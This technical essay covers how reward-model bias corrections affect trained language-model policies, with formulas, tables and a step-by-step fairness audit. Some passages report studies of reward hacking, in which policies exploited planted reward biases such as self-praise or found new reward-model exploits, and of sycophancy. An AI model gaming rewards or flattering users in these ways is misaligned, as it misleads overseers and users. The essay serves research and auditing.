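Another option is to limit what the reward model can learn from biased labels. *From Constitutions to Control* (Gaebler, Isley and colleagues, 2026) turns Anthropic's constitution for Claude, a public description of how the model should behave, into a rubric of 329 items. Each item describes one behaviour, such as overstating certainty. A language model scores an answer on each item, and the reward is a weighted sum of these scores. The researchers estimated the weights from AI rankings of answers, using 89 of the items, and could then change any weight by hand.

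Fitting the weights to rankings by the language model Gemma revealed a bias towards sycophancy, which received a positive weight although the constitution discourages it. Changing that weight to a penalty made the trained models' ratings of a text depend much less on whether the user had said they liked it. The effect held for poems and maths solutions, and also for arguments, which weren't in the training data.

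The rubric may succeed where removing a direction failed because its judge compares each answer with a new answer to the same prompt without the user's opinion. If the model would have agreed anyway, the agreement doesn't count as sycophantic. However, Gaebler and colleagues didn't test whether their models still accepted correct suggestions, the behavior that the earlier correction had harmed.

The researchers tested gender bias by asking models to recommend one of two jobs, one held mostly by women and the other mostly by men, to people with male or female names and pronouns. They corrupted the preference labels by switching some to favour the stereotypical job. They then trained ordinary and rubric-based reward models on these labels, used each to choose answers from a fixed pool, and trained language models on the chosen answers.

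As the researchers corrupted more labels, the share of stereotypical recommendations rose substantially with ordinary reward models but changed little with rubric-based ones. The pattern was the same for film recommendations, even though all the corrupted labels concerned jobs. The rubric's discrimination item measures only whether an answer changes with the person's gender. Recommending nursing to Mary and engineering to John gets the same score as the reverse, so no weight on that item can favour the stereotype.

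Another item could still favour stereotypical recommendations if its scores happened to correlate with them. Gaebler and colleagues acknowledge this, and they also warn that the bias could move to behaviours the rubric doesn't cover. Bias from real prejudice may be more likely to move this way than bias from randomly switched labels, because prejudice can come with other preferences, such as for a certain tone. The judge could also introduce bias. If it gives answers in African American English lower scores for clarity, for example, the reward will penalise the dialect even though the clarity item doesn't mention groups.

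The experiments tested only one group trait, gender. They also showed that raising the weight on helpfulness made answers more harmful and moved some models' political answers to the left. Checking for spillover between groups would require corrupting labels about gender and then measuring errors by race, dialect or religion.

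## What policy training does with a corrected reward model

Users rarely see a reward model's scores, only the answers of a policy trained to get high ones. Even when a correction to the reward model appears to cause no harm on a fixed test set, training a policy on the corrected scores can make results worse for another group.

### How rewards become probabilities

Policy training weighs a high reward against the penalty for moving away from the reference policy. For a single prompt, the aim is to make this quantity as large as possible:

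$$\sum_y \pi(y)\,r(y)\;-\;\beta\sum_y \pi(y)\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}.$$

The first sum is the average reward of the policy's answers. The second, called the KL divergence, measures how far the policy has moved from the reference policy and is zero if it hasn't moved. The number β sets the size of the penalty for moving.

*EXACT* (2026), a paper on adapting chatbots to individual users, gives a short derivation of the best policy. Setting the derivative to zero, while requiring the probabilities to add up to 1, shows that log(π/π_ref) must equal r/β plus a constant. This gives the formula introduced earlier, in which each answer's reference probability is multiplied by e^(reward/β) and the results are rescaled to add up to 1. For any β above zero, only this policy reaches the maximum. According to *Exponential families from a single KL identity* (2026), physicists know the formula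 as the Boltzmann distribution, control theorists derived versions of it in the 2000s, and language model researchers largely rediscovered it.

With β at 0.5, a one-point penalty makes an answer about 7.4 times less likely relative to an unpenalised one. With β at 2 the factor is 1.6, and with β at 0.1 it is about 22,000.

Doubling every reward has the same effect as halving β. A correction that shrinks the scores therefore weakens the training, even if the reward model still ranks every pair of answers the same way. The hedging correction described earlier cut one model's average score difference to about a quarter. If all differences shrank in that proportion, a policy trained with the same β would behave as though β were almost four times larger. (Some training programs rescale the rewards as they go, which changes the effective β again.)

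### Four equally good answers

Suppose a policy can give four equally good answers to a prompt. One is plain, one is in dialect D, one mentions group M, and one does both. The reward model takes off 1 point for the dialect and 0.5 points for mentioning the group. A developer then removes only the dialect penalty. With β = 0.5, the formula gives these results.

| Answer | Reference policy | Reward before | Policy before | Reward after | Policy after |
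|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 10% | 0 | 32.7% | 0 | 14.6% |
| In dialect D | 40% | −1 | 17.7% | 0 | 58.5% |
| Mentions M | 40% | −0.5 | 48.0% | −0.5 | 21.5% |
| Both | 10% | −1.5 | 1.6% | −0.5 | 5.4% |
| All answers in D | 50% | | 19.3% | | 63.9% |
| All answers mentioning M | 50% | | 49.7% | | 26.9% |

The share of answers mentioning M falls from about 50% to 27%, although the penalty for mentioning M stays at 0.5 points. Before the correction, these answers competed mainly with dialect answers, whose larger penalty roughly offset the penalty on M. Once the correction removes the dialect penalty, dialect answers gain much of the probability, and the penalty on M has its full effect.

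Dialect answers also end up above their original 50%, without any bonus for dialect. They rarely mention M, so they rarely incur the remaining penalty.

The result depends on how often the two features occur together in the reference policy's answers. The next table keeps the rewards and β the same and changes only the reference policy.

| D and M in the reference policy | Plain, D, M, both | Share mentioning M before | Share mentioning M after |
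|---|---|---|---|
| Rarely together | 10%, 40%, 40%, 10% | 50% | 27% |
| Unrelated | 25%, 25%, 25%, 25% | 27% | 27% |
| Usually together | 40%, 10%, 10%, 40% | 12% | 27% |

When D and M usually occur together, the same correction more than doubles the share of answers mentioning M, because the dialect penalty had also been making those answers less common. But an auditor who compared answers differing only in dialect, or only in whether they mention M, would find in all three cases that the dialect penalty has gone from 1 to 0 and the penalty on M is still 0.5.

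In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) studied how often a policy endorses a belief stated in the prompt. They derived that, to a first approximation, training makes a behaviour more common if the reference policy's answers that show it have a higher average reward than those that don't.

The example follows this rule. When D and M rarely occur together, answers that mention M have an average reward of −0.7 before the correction and the others −0.8, so training hardly changes the share of answers that mention M. After the correction, the averages are −0.5 and 0, and training reduces that share. When D and M usually occur together, the averages start much further apart, at −1.3 and −0.2, and the correction narrows the gap. In computational experiments on sycophancy, Shapira and colleagues found that such reward gaps were common and shifted the policy's behaviour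 in every configuration.

### Six possible outcomes

Lamparth and colleagues use the term "reward bias substitution" for cases where correcting one bias pushes the policy towards another. They compare a policy trained with the original reward model to one trained with the corrected version, asking whether the true quality of the answers changed and whether the policy changed its use of any other spurious feature. A feature is spurious if it carries no information about an answer's quality once the prompt and the other features are known.

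| True quality | Other spurious features unchanged | Another spurious feature changed |
|---|---|---|
| Rises | Successful mitigation | Contaminated success |
| Stays the same | Silent non-operation | Neutral bias substitution |
| Falls | Overcorrection | Harmful bias substitution |

These classes suit corrections for style, which aim to improve answers, better than they suit corrections for groups. In the four-answer example with D and M unrelated, removing the penalty raises the share of dialect answers from 12% to 50%, the same share as without any bias. But all four answers are equally good, so quality can't rise, and the result counts as a silent non-operation.

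The classes also ignore whether a share moves toward or away from its original value. If D and M usually occur together, the correction raises the share of answers mentioning M from 12% to 27%, closer to the original 50%. If they rarely occur together, the correction lowers the share from 50% to 27%. Both count as neutral bias substitution, although the first is a helpful spillover and the second a harmful one. Anyone who applies the scheme to groups would need to record which way each share moved and what it was without the biased reward.

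Developers usually estimate a bias on some collection of answers before removing it, and the choice of collection can also change the outcome. Suppose a reward model scores very short and very long answers higher than medium ones. In a collection of mostly short answers, scores fall with length, so a correction would add points for length. In a collection of longer answers, scores rise with length, so the correction would subtract points. Lamparth and colleagues simulated such a case and found that, with everything else fixed, one collection led to a contaminated success and another to harmful bias substitution.

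### Why a fixed test set can't tell these outcomes apart

Lamparth and colleagues proved that a fixed test set can give exactly the same results for a successful mitigation, a contaminated success, a harmful substitution and an overcorrection. This holds for any score computed from the test set, including accuracy, win rates and the correlation between reward and length, even if the auditor knows the true quality of every test answer.

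Their proof constructs one correction that leads to all four outcomes. Each answer has three numbers, which we can call length, confidence and quality. Only quality matters to people, but the reward model adds up all three. The correction removes length from the sum. In the test set, the three numbers are unrelated, and each has a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 1.

The reward model, the correction and the test set stay the same throughout, so the test results do too. Only the reference policy varies, in how length correlates with confidence and quality in its answers. Rewarding length also increases features that correlate positively with length, and the correction removes that increase. If the correlation between length and another feature is ρ, removing the reward for length changes the policy's average for that feature by −ρ/β. The table uses β = 1.

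| Correlation of length with confidence | Correlation of length with quality | Change in confidence | Change in quality | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.5 | 0 | +0.5 | Successful mitigation |
| 0.5 | −0.5 | −0.5 | +0.5 | Contaminated success |
| 0.5 | 0.1 | −0.5 | −0.1 | Harmful bias substitution |
| 0 | 0.5 | 0 | −0.5 | Overcorrection |

(The proof allows any correlation between 0 and 0.5 where the table has 0.1.)

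In the paper's example of harmful substitution, average confidence falls from 1.5 to 1.0. The policy therefore exploits the second spurious feature less than before, although the word "substitution" suggests it would exploit it more. But the theorem doesn't depend on this decrease. With a correlation of −0.5 instead of 0.5, confidence rises from 0.5 to 1.0, and the test results are still identical.

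The proof holds only if the test answers differ from those the reference policy would give. If the test answers come from the reference policy and β is known, an auditor can estimate what both trained policies would do by weighting each answer by e^(reward/β), once with the old rewards and once with the new. The tables for the four-answer example were calculated this way. The method becomes unreliable if training favours answers that the reference policy gives very rarely, because the sample will contain few or none of them. The proof also assumes that rewards and features can't be infinitely large, which is true of real answers.

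The theorem shows that test results can mislead, but not how often. Lamparth and colleagues cite a study in which Wen and colleagues trained ten reward models on data with varying amounts of label noise and then optimised policies against them. The reward models' accuracy on RewardBench had a rank correlation with policy performance of 0.75 under best-of-N sampling and 0.61 under reinforcement learning. A fixed test is therefore useful for choosing between reward models, but it is much weaker evidence about a particular correction, especially one designed to remove the correlation that the test measures.

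### What would be enough

A second theorem states that an auditor can identify the outcome from the two trained policies' answers by measuring the change in average quality and in the average of every other spurious feature. The proof is almost immediate because these changes define the outcomes. The result also covers direct preference optimisation, which has the same formula for the best policy.

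The assumptions are demanding. The auditor must have a measure of true quality and a complete list of spurious features, and the features must be able to vary separately. The basic theorem also assumes that both policies are fully optimised and that their averages are known exactly. With real samples, each change has a margin of error, and Lamparth and colleagues recommend treating any change within that margin as zero. They acknowledge that an audit can rule out substitution only among the features it measured.

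Averages can hide changes too. A policy might mention a religious group less often in answers about holidays and more often in answers about terrorism, while the overall share stays the same. An auditor using the definitions would find no change unless they had listed the two kinds of mention separately.

### A length penalty that reduced accuracy

Lamparth and colleagues also trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a small chatbot, for 600 steps against the reward model Skywork-Llama-8B. The algorithm, GRPO, generates several answers to each prompt (here four) and reinforces those that score above the group's average. To discourage long answers, the researchers subtracted 0, 4 or 8 points per 100 tokens (word fragments). They trained four models at each setting, with different random seeds.

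They then tested the models on 1,000 trivia questions from TriviaQA, asking for an answer and the probability that it was right. They also used 1,000 multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a test of general knowledge.

| Measure | Before training | No penalty | Penalty of 4 | Penalty of 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average length (tokens) | 192 | 204 | 188 | 170 |
| Average stated confidence | 0.81 | 0.80 | 0.82 | 0.84 |
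| TriviaQA accuracy | 0.56 | 0.56 | 0.52 | 0.41 |
| AUC of stated confidence | 0.71 | 0.72 | 0.71 | 0.65 |
| MMLU accuracy | 0.60 | 0.61 | 0.61 | 0.62 |

The AUC is the probability that a correct answer comes with higher confidence than an incorrect one. With the larger penalty, the models wrote shorter answers, as intended. They also became more confident and less accurate, and their confidence became a weaker indicator of whether they were right. Training without the penalty had none of these effects, so the penalty must have caused them. Lamparth and colleagues classify the result as harmful bias substitution.

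The gap between stated confidence and accuracy grew by 19 percentage points, of which 15 came from more wrong answers and 4 from higher confidence. The size of the drop in accuracy is uncertain. The 95% interval for accuracy is 0.29 to 0.52 with the larger penalty, compared with 0.53 to 0.58 without a penalty.

The proposed explanation is that reward models give higher scores to confident answers, and that a model can shorten an answer by leaving out hedges. Fein and colleagues had found that several reward models, including this one, give lower scores to correct answers that are hedged. But the experiment didn't test whether the reward for confidence caused the change in the policy. The penalty may instead have damaged the model's ability to answer questions in its own words. The steady MMLU score doesn't rule this out, since those questions need only a single letter. Lamparth and colleagues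 also didn't count refusals, and they tested only one policy, one reward model and one set of training prompts.

Some biases got worse, but sycophancy showed no clear trend. The researchers measured it by asking the models "are you sure?" and counting how often they abandoned a correct answer. The models did so in 58% of cases without a penalty, 65% with the smaller penalty and 60% with the larger one. The untrained model already did so 65% of the time, so there may have been little room for an increase.

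The experiment used a β of 0.02. Under the formula, a one-point difference in reward would then change the relative odds of two answers by a factor of e^50. Real training stops long before that point, so the experiment is evidence about the direction in which a correction can push a policy, but not a test of the formula's exact predictions.

Retraining the reward model may not solve the problem either. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (2026) describes a method that detects, during training, how a policy exploits its reward model. The researchers collected answers that used these exploits, paired each preferred answer with one of them, and trained a new reward model with the pairs. A policy trained against the new model still found exploits, most of them different from the ones found with the original. This is further evidence that biases move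 during policy training, though some of the new exploits may also have worked on the original reward model but earned less reward than the old ones.

### Two published corrections under selection

Lamparth and colleagues also re-tested two published length corrections on five reward models. Fein and colleagues' method removes a direction from the activations. Huang and colleagues' method fits a curve to the relationship between length and reward and subtracts the curve from the scores.

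The re-test used best-of-N sampling instead of training. A small language model generated 64 answers to each prompt, and each reward model selected the answer it scored highest, once with the correction and once without. The prompts were 512 general requests from AlpacaEval and 807 maths problems from GSM8K.

On AlpacaEval, subtracting the curve reduced the average size of the correlation between length and reward from 0.316 to 0.037 across all answers to all prompts. But best-of-N sampling compares only answers to the same prompt, and among those the average size of the correlation rose slightly, from 0.103 to 0.116. On GSM8K, the same-prompt average rose from 0.076 to 0.096. The correction had removed a pattern between prompts that has no effect on which answer is selected.

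The table gives the correlations within AlpacaEval prompts and the length-adjusted win rate, which is how often a judge preferred the answer chosen with the correction to the one chosen without it. A win rate below 50% means the correction made the chosen answers worse.

| Reward model | Correlation, uncorrected | Correlation, curve subtracted | Correlation, direction removed | Win rate, curve subtracted | Win rate, direction removed |
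|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 0.168 | 0.048 | 0.005 | 50.4% | 54.4% |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | −0.061 | −0.099 | −0.011 | 48.7% | 46.2% |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 0.134 | −0.065 | 0.087 | 50.1% | 51.5% |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 0.065 | −0.138 | 0.032 | 48.2% | 51.7% |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 0.088 | −0.228 | 0.041 | 51.2% | 51.8% |

Subtracting the curve made the chosen answers significantly worse for two reward models and better for two. For AllenAI-Llama-8B, it also lowered accuracy on the maths problems from 71.5% to 67.9%. Removing the direction did better overall, improving the answers in four cases and worsening them in one. That decline was the largest in the table, even though the correction had almost eliminated the correlation within prompts.

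Even the correlation within prompts is therefore a poor guide to whether a correction helps. In another example, subtracting the curve gave Skywork-Qwen-0.6B the strongest bias against length in the table, yet the answers it chose improved slightly.

Nobody measured confidence, sycophancy or other features of the chosen answers, so it isn't clear whether the failures were overcorrections or substitutions. The comparison between the methods calls for some caution because Lamparth and Fein, who co-wrote both papers, were testing their own method against a competitor's. They also ran the competing method at its default setting, as its original authors had done, without tuning it for each reward model.

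### Thirty published corrections

Lamparth and colleagues surveyed 30 published corrections to see what evidence each paper gives about the resulting policies, and they divided the papers into three groups.

| Evidence about the resulting policy | Papers |
|---|---|
| Quality fell in at least one setting | 5 |
| Quality improved, but other features mostly unmeasured | 12 |
| No measurement that isolates the correction's effect on quality | 13 |

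Two of the five failures come from the re-tests above. A third is length balancing, which had already made Bu and colleagues' reward model less accurate. When they trained a policy with it, the policy's average answer shrank from 198 tokens to 125. An AI judge preferred this policy in 25% of comparisons and the policy trained without the correction in 45%. Their adaptive method did better, winning 37% of comparisons and losing 28%.

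Of the 12 papers that found better answers, several measured the length of the policy's answers, but length was often the feature they were correcting. One paper also counted refusals of harmless requests, which were 0.1 to 0.7 percentage points more common with the correction. None of the 30 papers measured how confident the policy's answers were.

Some of those 12 may well have removed a bias without side effects, so the survey doesn't show that most corrections fail. Its standard is also strict, since a paper can meet it only by tracking a stated list of features that the correction wasn't meant to change.

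Tests on existing answers can miss a remaining bias, as Park and colleagues' study of direct preference optimisation shows. In this method, the change in an answer's probability during training acts as its reward. With ordinary training, this reward was only weakly related to length on the preference data, but strongly related to it on answers that the trained policy wrote. Adding a length penalty made the answers shorter, but length still explained 19% to 37% of the variation in reward on the policy's own answers in 11 of 12 settings.

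### From style to groups

All of these experiments concern style. None sorted answers by the group mentioned or the dialect used, so there is no direct evidence that correcting a reward model's bias about one group makes a trained policy treat another group worse.

The same formula applies to groups because it uses only rewards and reference probabilities. It works the same way whether a penalty falls on long answers or on answers that mention Muslims. Reward models also have several group biases at once, so one can hide another. Ghazaryan and Dönmez, for example, found a reward model that favoured stereotypes about religion and disfavoured those about gender.

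Evidence is missing on how group features occur together in chatbot answers. The four-answer example shows that this overlap determines whether a correction helps another group, harms it or has no effect. Lamparth and colleagues measured the link between length and sycophancy in thousands of existing answers. A similar count for dialects and mentions of groups would show where to expect side effects, and it wouldn't require any training.

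The effects may often be small, because many group features are rare in chatbots' answers. Suppose 1% of the reference policy's answers are in dialect D, none of those mention M, and half of the others do. Removing the one-point dialect penalty then lowers the share of answers mentioning M by less than half a percentage point.

Experiments with deliberately biased rewards also suggest that models are slower to learn to exploit a bias when the behaviour it favours is rare in their answers. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) added one of four biases to the reward, favouring certain words, certain formats, certain tones or self-praise, and trained models on two datasets. The models learned to exploit the bias in six of the eight combinations. The exceptions were tone on one dataset and format on the other. The researchers suspect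 that these behaviours were too rare in the models' answers for training to discover them quickly.

But a feature that is rare overall can be common in answers to certain prompts. A chatbot seldom mentions a religion when it fixes computer code, but it often does when it writes about holidays, marriage or war. The formula applies to each prompt separately, so a correction could change those answers considerably while hardly changing the average over all prompts.

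Group biases that depend only on the question cancel out in the formula, so removing them doesn't change the ideal policy. But a correction for style could still affect the people who ask those questions. The length penalty lowered the models' accuracy on trivia questions by 15 points, and nobody has checked whether the loss was larger for questions about some groups or in some dialects.

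## How to audit a reward model before and after a correction

An audit of a correction compares the original and corrected reward models on the same prompts and answers. The auditor counts the errors the correction removes and the errors it adds in each group. The auditor should settle the first four steps below, and the margins in the seventh, before seeing any results, because otherwise it's easy to pick groups and margins that make the correction look good.

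### 1. Write down what the scores decide

If the scores only rank answers to the same prompt, as in policy training and best-of-N sampling, an error means that a worse answer scores higher than a better one. This harms the person who asked or the people the answer describes. If the developer also uses a score threshold to filter training data, wrongly discarding examples in a dialect can affect every later user who speaks it. A correction can pass the audit for one use and fail it for the other, because shifting all the scores for a prompt equally can change which examples pass the threshold but doesn't change how the answers rank.

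The auditor also has to decide which users' prompts the results should apply to. Singh, Xia and colleagues (2023), in *A Brief Tutorial on Sample Size Calculations for Fairness Audits*, advise defining this population first. If the auditor can't sample real users' prompts, the conclusions hold only for the population they did sample.

### 2. List the groups and features to track

The list should include groups that the correction doesn't target. The labels in BBQ, which Elle used to audit reward models, are one ready-made list. They cover age, disability, gender, physical appearance, race and religion, and they include Hindus and atheists, two groups Surana couldn't test because there were too few comments. For stylistic features, Lamparth and colleagues recommend tracking at least length, confidence and sycophancy, and suggest adding formatting, hedging and the position of an answer in a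 list.

An auditor can't check every combination of items on the list, but can count how often each pair occurs together in a few thousand of the reference policy's answers. A correction is most likely to have side effects where two items occur together unusually often or unusually rarely, so those pairs matter most.

Dividing the results by type of task also helps. *Accuracy Is Not Enough* (2026), an audit of software that predicts what students have learned, found that the bias on the worst-affected skill was five times as large as the overall figure. In one dataset, 71% of students had no label for socioeconomic status, so the socioeconomic part of the audit covered only a minority of them.

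### 3. Combine matched pairs with natural text

The two texts in a matched pair are meant to differ only in the group they mention or the dialect they use, so that any difference in score comes from that change. But making the change can introduce other differences. All 17 reward models that Mire and colleagues tested preferred mainstream English on machine-translated text, but the results on human-written text were mixed. SOLAR-10.7B favoured mainstream English on the machine-translated text, with an effect size of 0.47, but favoured the dialect on the human-written text, with an effect size of 0.65. *Fidelity Preference, Not Demographic Preference* (2026), an audit of models that score images, likewise reports that simple synthetic tests get both the direction and the size of a bias wrong.

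Matched pairs can also hide a bias if the scorer is a general-purpose language model, which some developers use in place of a trained reward model. In *FairFund-Bench* (2026), 14 language models divided $10,000 among people asking for aid. When the requests differed only in race, the typical model split the money equally every time. When the people's situations also differed, it split the money equally in only 2% of cases, and the gaps between groups were about three to four times as large.

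Equal treatment of identical texts may be weak evidence of fairness. Vohra and Ravikiran (2026), in *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, had five language models rank job, loan and medical cases. The models always ranked cases equally when they differed only in the race signalled by the name, but they did the same when the cases differed only in a hobby or a neighbourhood.

An ordinary reward model has the opposite problem. It almost never produces a tie, so even a tiny bias looks large, as in the prefix tests by Kumar and colleagues. The auditor can avoid both problems by including pairs in which one answer is also clearly better, and checking whether the bias is strong enough to make the model rank the worse answer higher.

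Natural text shows how the model behaves on what people actually write, but one group's texts may be better than another's. In one part of Vohra and Ravikiran's study, Black applicants seemed to score 0.32 points lower than white applicants. The Black applicants' applications in that sample happened to be weaker, and when the groups were compared on the same applications, the difference was 0.01. The auditor should therefore compare groups only on texts of similar quality.

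Several people from the groups concerned should label each item. If they split six to four on which answer is better, the auditor shouldn't count either ranking as a clear error. Lamparth and colleagues add that whoever judges quality shouldn't work from the specification behind the reward model, since they would likely share its mistakes.

### 4. Decide how many items to collect

Singh and colleagues give a formula for the number of items needed to detect a gap between two groups. With equal samples, each group needs

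$$n = \frac{(z_{\text{alarm}}+z_{\text{power}})^2\,(\sigma_1^2+\sigma_2^2)}{(\tau-U)^2}.$$

Here τ is the gap the auditor wants to detect and U is the largest gap they would tolerate. For an error rate q, the variance σ² is q(1 − q). The two z values are 1.96 for a 5% risk of a false alarm and 0.84 for an 80% chance of detecting the gap if it exists (80% power).

Suppose the auditor wants to tell a false positive rate of 5% from one of 10% and tolerates no gap. The variances are 0.0475 and 0.09, so each group needs 7.85 × 0.1375 / 0.05², or about 430 benign texts. If the auditor tolerates a gap of two points, each group needs about 1,200, because a five-point gap is harder to tell from a two-point gap than from none.

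An audit of eight groups and two kinds of error involves 16 tests. If each has a 5% risk of a false alarm, at least one false alarm is likely, so the auditor can divide the 5% by 16. Each group then needs about 790 benign texts, which means labelling almost 1,200 texts per group if a third of them are violating. Only 0.6% of Surana's test comments mentioned gay or lesbian people, so a random sample would need more than 120,000 comments to include 790 of these. The auditor has to sample each group separately instead.

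An auditor needs fewer preference pairs to compare a reward model before and after a correction if both versions score the same pairs. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) recommends comparing two models question by question for this reason. Suppose a correction lowers accuracy on a group from 80% to 75% by adding errors on 8% of pairs and fixing errors on 3%. Detecting this drop takes about 340 pairs with shared pairs, but about 1,090 for each version with separate samples.

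| What the auditor wants to know | Items per group, one check | Items per group, 16 checks |
|---|---|---|
| Do two groups' FPRs differ (5% against 10%)? | 430 | 790 |
| Did accuracy fall from 80% to 75%? (separate samples, number for each) | 1,090 | 2,000 |
| Did accuracy fall from 80% to 75%? (same pairs) | 340 | 620 |
| Can the auditor rule out a fall of 3 points? (same pairs) | 690 | 1,640 |

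Unlike the first three rows, which are for finding harm, the last row is for showing that a model is fair. A small audit that finds no harm is only weak evidence that there is none. Singh and colleagues note that a company auditing its own model may want to reverse the test, so that the company has to produce evidence that the model is fair. *Statistical Inference for Fairness Auditing* (2023) has separate procedures for flagging a disparity and for certifying that a disparity is small.

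For the last row, suppose a harmless correction improves the result on 5% of pairs and worsens it on another 5%. The auditor needs about 690 pairs for an 80% chance of ruling out a three-point fall in one group. But with 16 independent checks, each with that 80% chance, the correction will pass all of them only 3% of the time. For an 80% chance of passing all 16, each check needs a 98.6% chance of passing, which takes about 1,640 pairs.

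These numbers assume that the items are independent. Ten paraphrases each of 100 questions provide less information than 1,000 separate questions, so *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) resamples whole questions when it calculates uncertainty. It also cites a finding by Messing that the standard errors in typical evaluations of language models are 40% to 60% too small. If the true standard error is twice the reported one, the auditor needs four times as much data to reach the planned precision.

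Some groups will be too small to test reliably whatever the auditor does. *KAISEN* (2026), a method for auditing medical risk models, marks groups below a minimum size instead of testing them, and doesn't treat a weak estimate as evidence that no disparity exists. Testing small groups can also produce false alarms. In simulations for *Tolerance-Based Fairness Auditing* (2026), with 1,000 observations spread over 26 groups, two of the four methods flagged fair groups much too often.

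### 5. Score the same items with both reward models

The auditor then runs both versions on every item and measures:

- accuracy on each of the four kinds of pair, depending on whether the better and the worse answer are group-marked
- how often group-marked answers beat equally good unmarked ones
- how many good examples a filter discards and how many bad ones it keeps, if the developer uses a threshold
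- the standard deviation of the scores, both overall and among answers to the same prompt.

The auditor should report errors fixed and errors added separately. If a correction fixes 80 pairs and breaks 80 others, accuracy stays the same, but different people now get the worse answers. For a filter, the auditor should test the correction at two thresholds, the old one and one that keeps the same share of examples as before. Otherwise, a correction that raises every score will seem to have fixed the wrongly discarded examples when it has only made the filter more lenient.

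The spread of the scores affects how strongly the reward influences policy training, and the spread can change while accuracy stays the same. Rescaling the corrected scores to their old spread lets the auditor separate this effect from the rest of the correction.

Two controls help check whether the audit works. In the first, the developer retrains the original reward model with a different random seed and no correction, then compares the two copies to measure how much group errors vary by chance between training runs. Surana's single runs couldn't show this variation.

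For the second control, the auditor plants a known bias, for example by subtracting half a point from every answer that mentions one group, and checks whether the audit detects it. When Vohra and Ravikiran planted a disparity of 0.50 in their rankings, they measured 0.48. When they planted one of 0.10, they measured 0.08, with an interval from −0.07 to 0.22, so their audit couldn't distinguish a bias of that size from no bias.

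### 6. Let both reward models choose new answers

A fixed test set can't show what a policy will do with the corrected scores, as the theorem in the previous section proves. Lamparth and colleagues cite a study by Shen and colleagues in which extra training changed a reward model's accuracy on preference tests by at most one point, but human raters found the resulting policy significantly more useful (57.8% against 50.9%). This was a single training run, but it shows that accuracy tests may miss changes in a reward model that affect the policy.

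The check that takes the least work is best-of-N sampling. A reference policy generates, say, 16 answers to each prompt, and the reward models from before and after the correction each pick the best one. If they pick the same answer, the correction hasn't changed the result for that prompt, so judges only need to compare answers where the picks differ.

Best-of-N uses only the order of the scores, so it doesn't show the effect of a change in their spread. If the spread has changed and the developer doesn't plan to rescale the scores, the auditor needs short training runs with each version of the reward model, using several random seeds because results vary between runs.

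Lamparth and colleagues recommend using at least two reference policies from different model families, because the same correction can help with one and do harm with another. One should be the policy the developer plans to train. A policy's answers to the same prompt also vary by chance, and *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) found that this variation usually adds more noise than the choice of questions. Repeating the procedure with fresh answers to each prompt and averaging the results can make much smaller differences detectable.

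### 7. Apply a margin fixed in advance

The auditor accepts the correction only if errors fall for the target group and don't rise by more than a set margin for any other group on the list. For a group with n items, let a be the number of errors added and f the number fixed. The change in the error rate and its standard error are

$$\Delta = \frac{a-f}{n}, \qquad \text{SE} = \frac{1}{n}\sqrt{a+f-\frac{(a-f)^2}{n}}.$$

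The upper limit, Δ + 1.645 × SE, is the largest increase plausible at 95% confidence. A group passes if its upper limit is below the margin. If the lower limit, Δ − 1.645 × SE, is above the margin, the correction has clearly done too much harm. If the margin falls between the two limits, the result is undecided and the auditor needs more data.

Lamparth and colleagues ignore any change within its margin of error, which works for sorting outcomes into classes. As a rule for accepting corrections, it would let more harm to small groups go unnoticed, because their margins of error are widest. If a correction is accepted only when the upper confidence limit on each group's increase in error is below a fixed margin, a lack of data counts against the correction instead.

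The size of the margin is a judgement, but the auditor can give reasons for it. *Target leakage, not model class, explains reported accuracy in survey-based cardiovascular screening* (2026) fixed a margin of 0.005 in AUC before comparing its models. This was smaller than any difference likely to matter, about a tenth of the effect under study, and close to the variation between random seeds. For a reward model, the auditor can estimate random variation from the retrained copy in step 5. A margin smaller than that variation would reject many corrections by chance. For groups with very low error rates, the auditor should also limit the ratio of the error rate after the correction to the rate before it, since an increase from 1% to 3% triples the errors.

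### An invented example

The figures in this example are invented. A reward model scores answers that mention Muslims too low, and its developer retrains it to remove the penalty. The auditor also tracks prompts about Hindus, prompts about Sikhs and prompts in African American English, with a margin of three percentage points.

Each group has 1,600 fixed pairs and 1,600 prompts for best-of-16 sampling, except Sikhs, for whom the auditor could find only 150 of each. An error is a wrong ranking on the fixed pairs, or a chosen answer that judges call wrong or insulting in the best-of-16 test. The table shows the change in the error rate in percentage points, with the upper limit in brackets.

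| Prompts | Fixed pairs | Best-of-16, policy A | Best-of-16, policy B |
|---|---|---|---|
| About Muslims (target) | −11.0 (−9.4) | −6.0 (−4.7) | −5.5 (−4.2) |
| About Hindus | +0.5 (+1.6) | +0.5 (+1.3) | +4.5 (+5.7) |
| In African American English | +1.0 (+2.2) | +0.5 (+1.5) | +0.5 (+1.5) |
| About Sikhs | 0.0 (+3.5) | 0.0 (+3.8) | 0.0 (+4.1) |

The correction works for its target in all three tests. On the fixed pairs, it also passes for Hindus and for African American English. With policy B, however, the error rate on prompts about Hindus rises from 9.0% to 13.5%. The correction fixes 32 errors on these prompts but adds 104, and the lower limit of the increase, 3.3 points, is above the margin.

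The judges' notes explain the increase. Policy B sometimes confuses the two religions, for example by describing a Muslim wedding when someone asks about a Hindu one. The old penalty for mentioning Muslims was a bias, but it happened to stop the reward model from choosing these answers. Policy A rarely makes this mistake, and the fixed pairs included few examples of it.

For Sikhs, the error rate doesn't change, but the upper limits are above three points, so the auditor can't clear the correction for this group without more prompts.

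The developer could add training pairs in which the worse answer confuses the two religions, and retrain the reward model again. The next audit would need new prompts, because the developer would have designed the fix around failures on the old ones.

### When a no-harm rule blocks a useful trade

Critics can object that such a rule protects the existing distribution of errors, however unfair. In the example with policy B, the correction removes 88 errors on prompts about Muslims and adds 72 on prompts about Hindus. Total errors fall, and the highest error rate among the four groups falls from 16.0% to 13.5%. Someone who wants the fewest errors and someone who cares most about the worst-off group would both accept the correction, but the rule rejects it.

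The problem also arises with real data. Both of Surana's corrections improved the ranking of harmless comments about groups but worsened the ranking of toxic ones. A strict rule would reject both corrections, even on a site where false flags do far more damage than misses. It would also reject any version of the change in Johnson County, because the mental health programme there had a fixed number of places.

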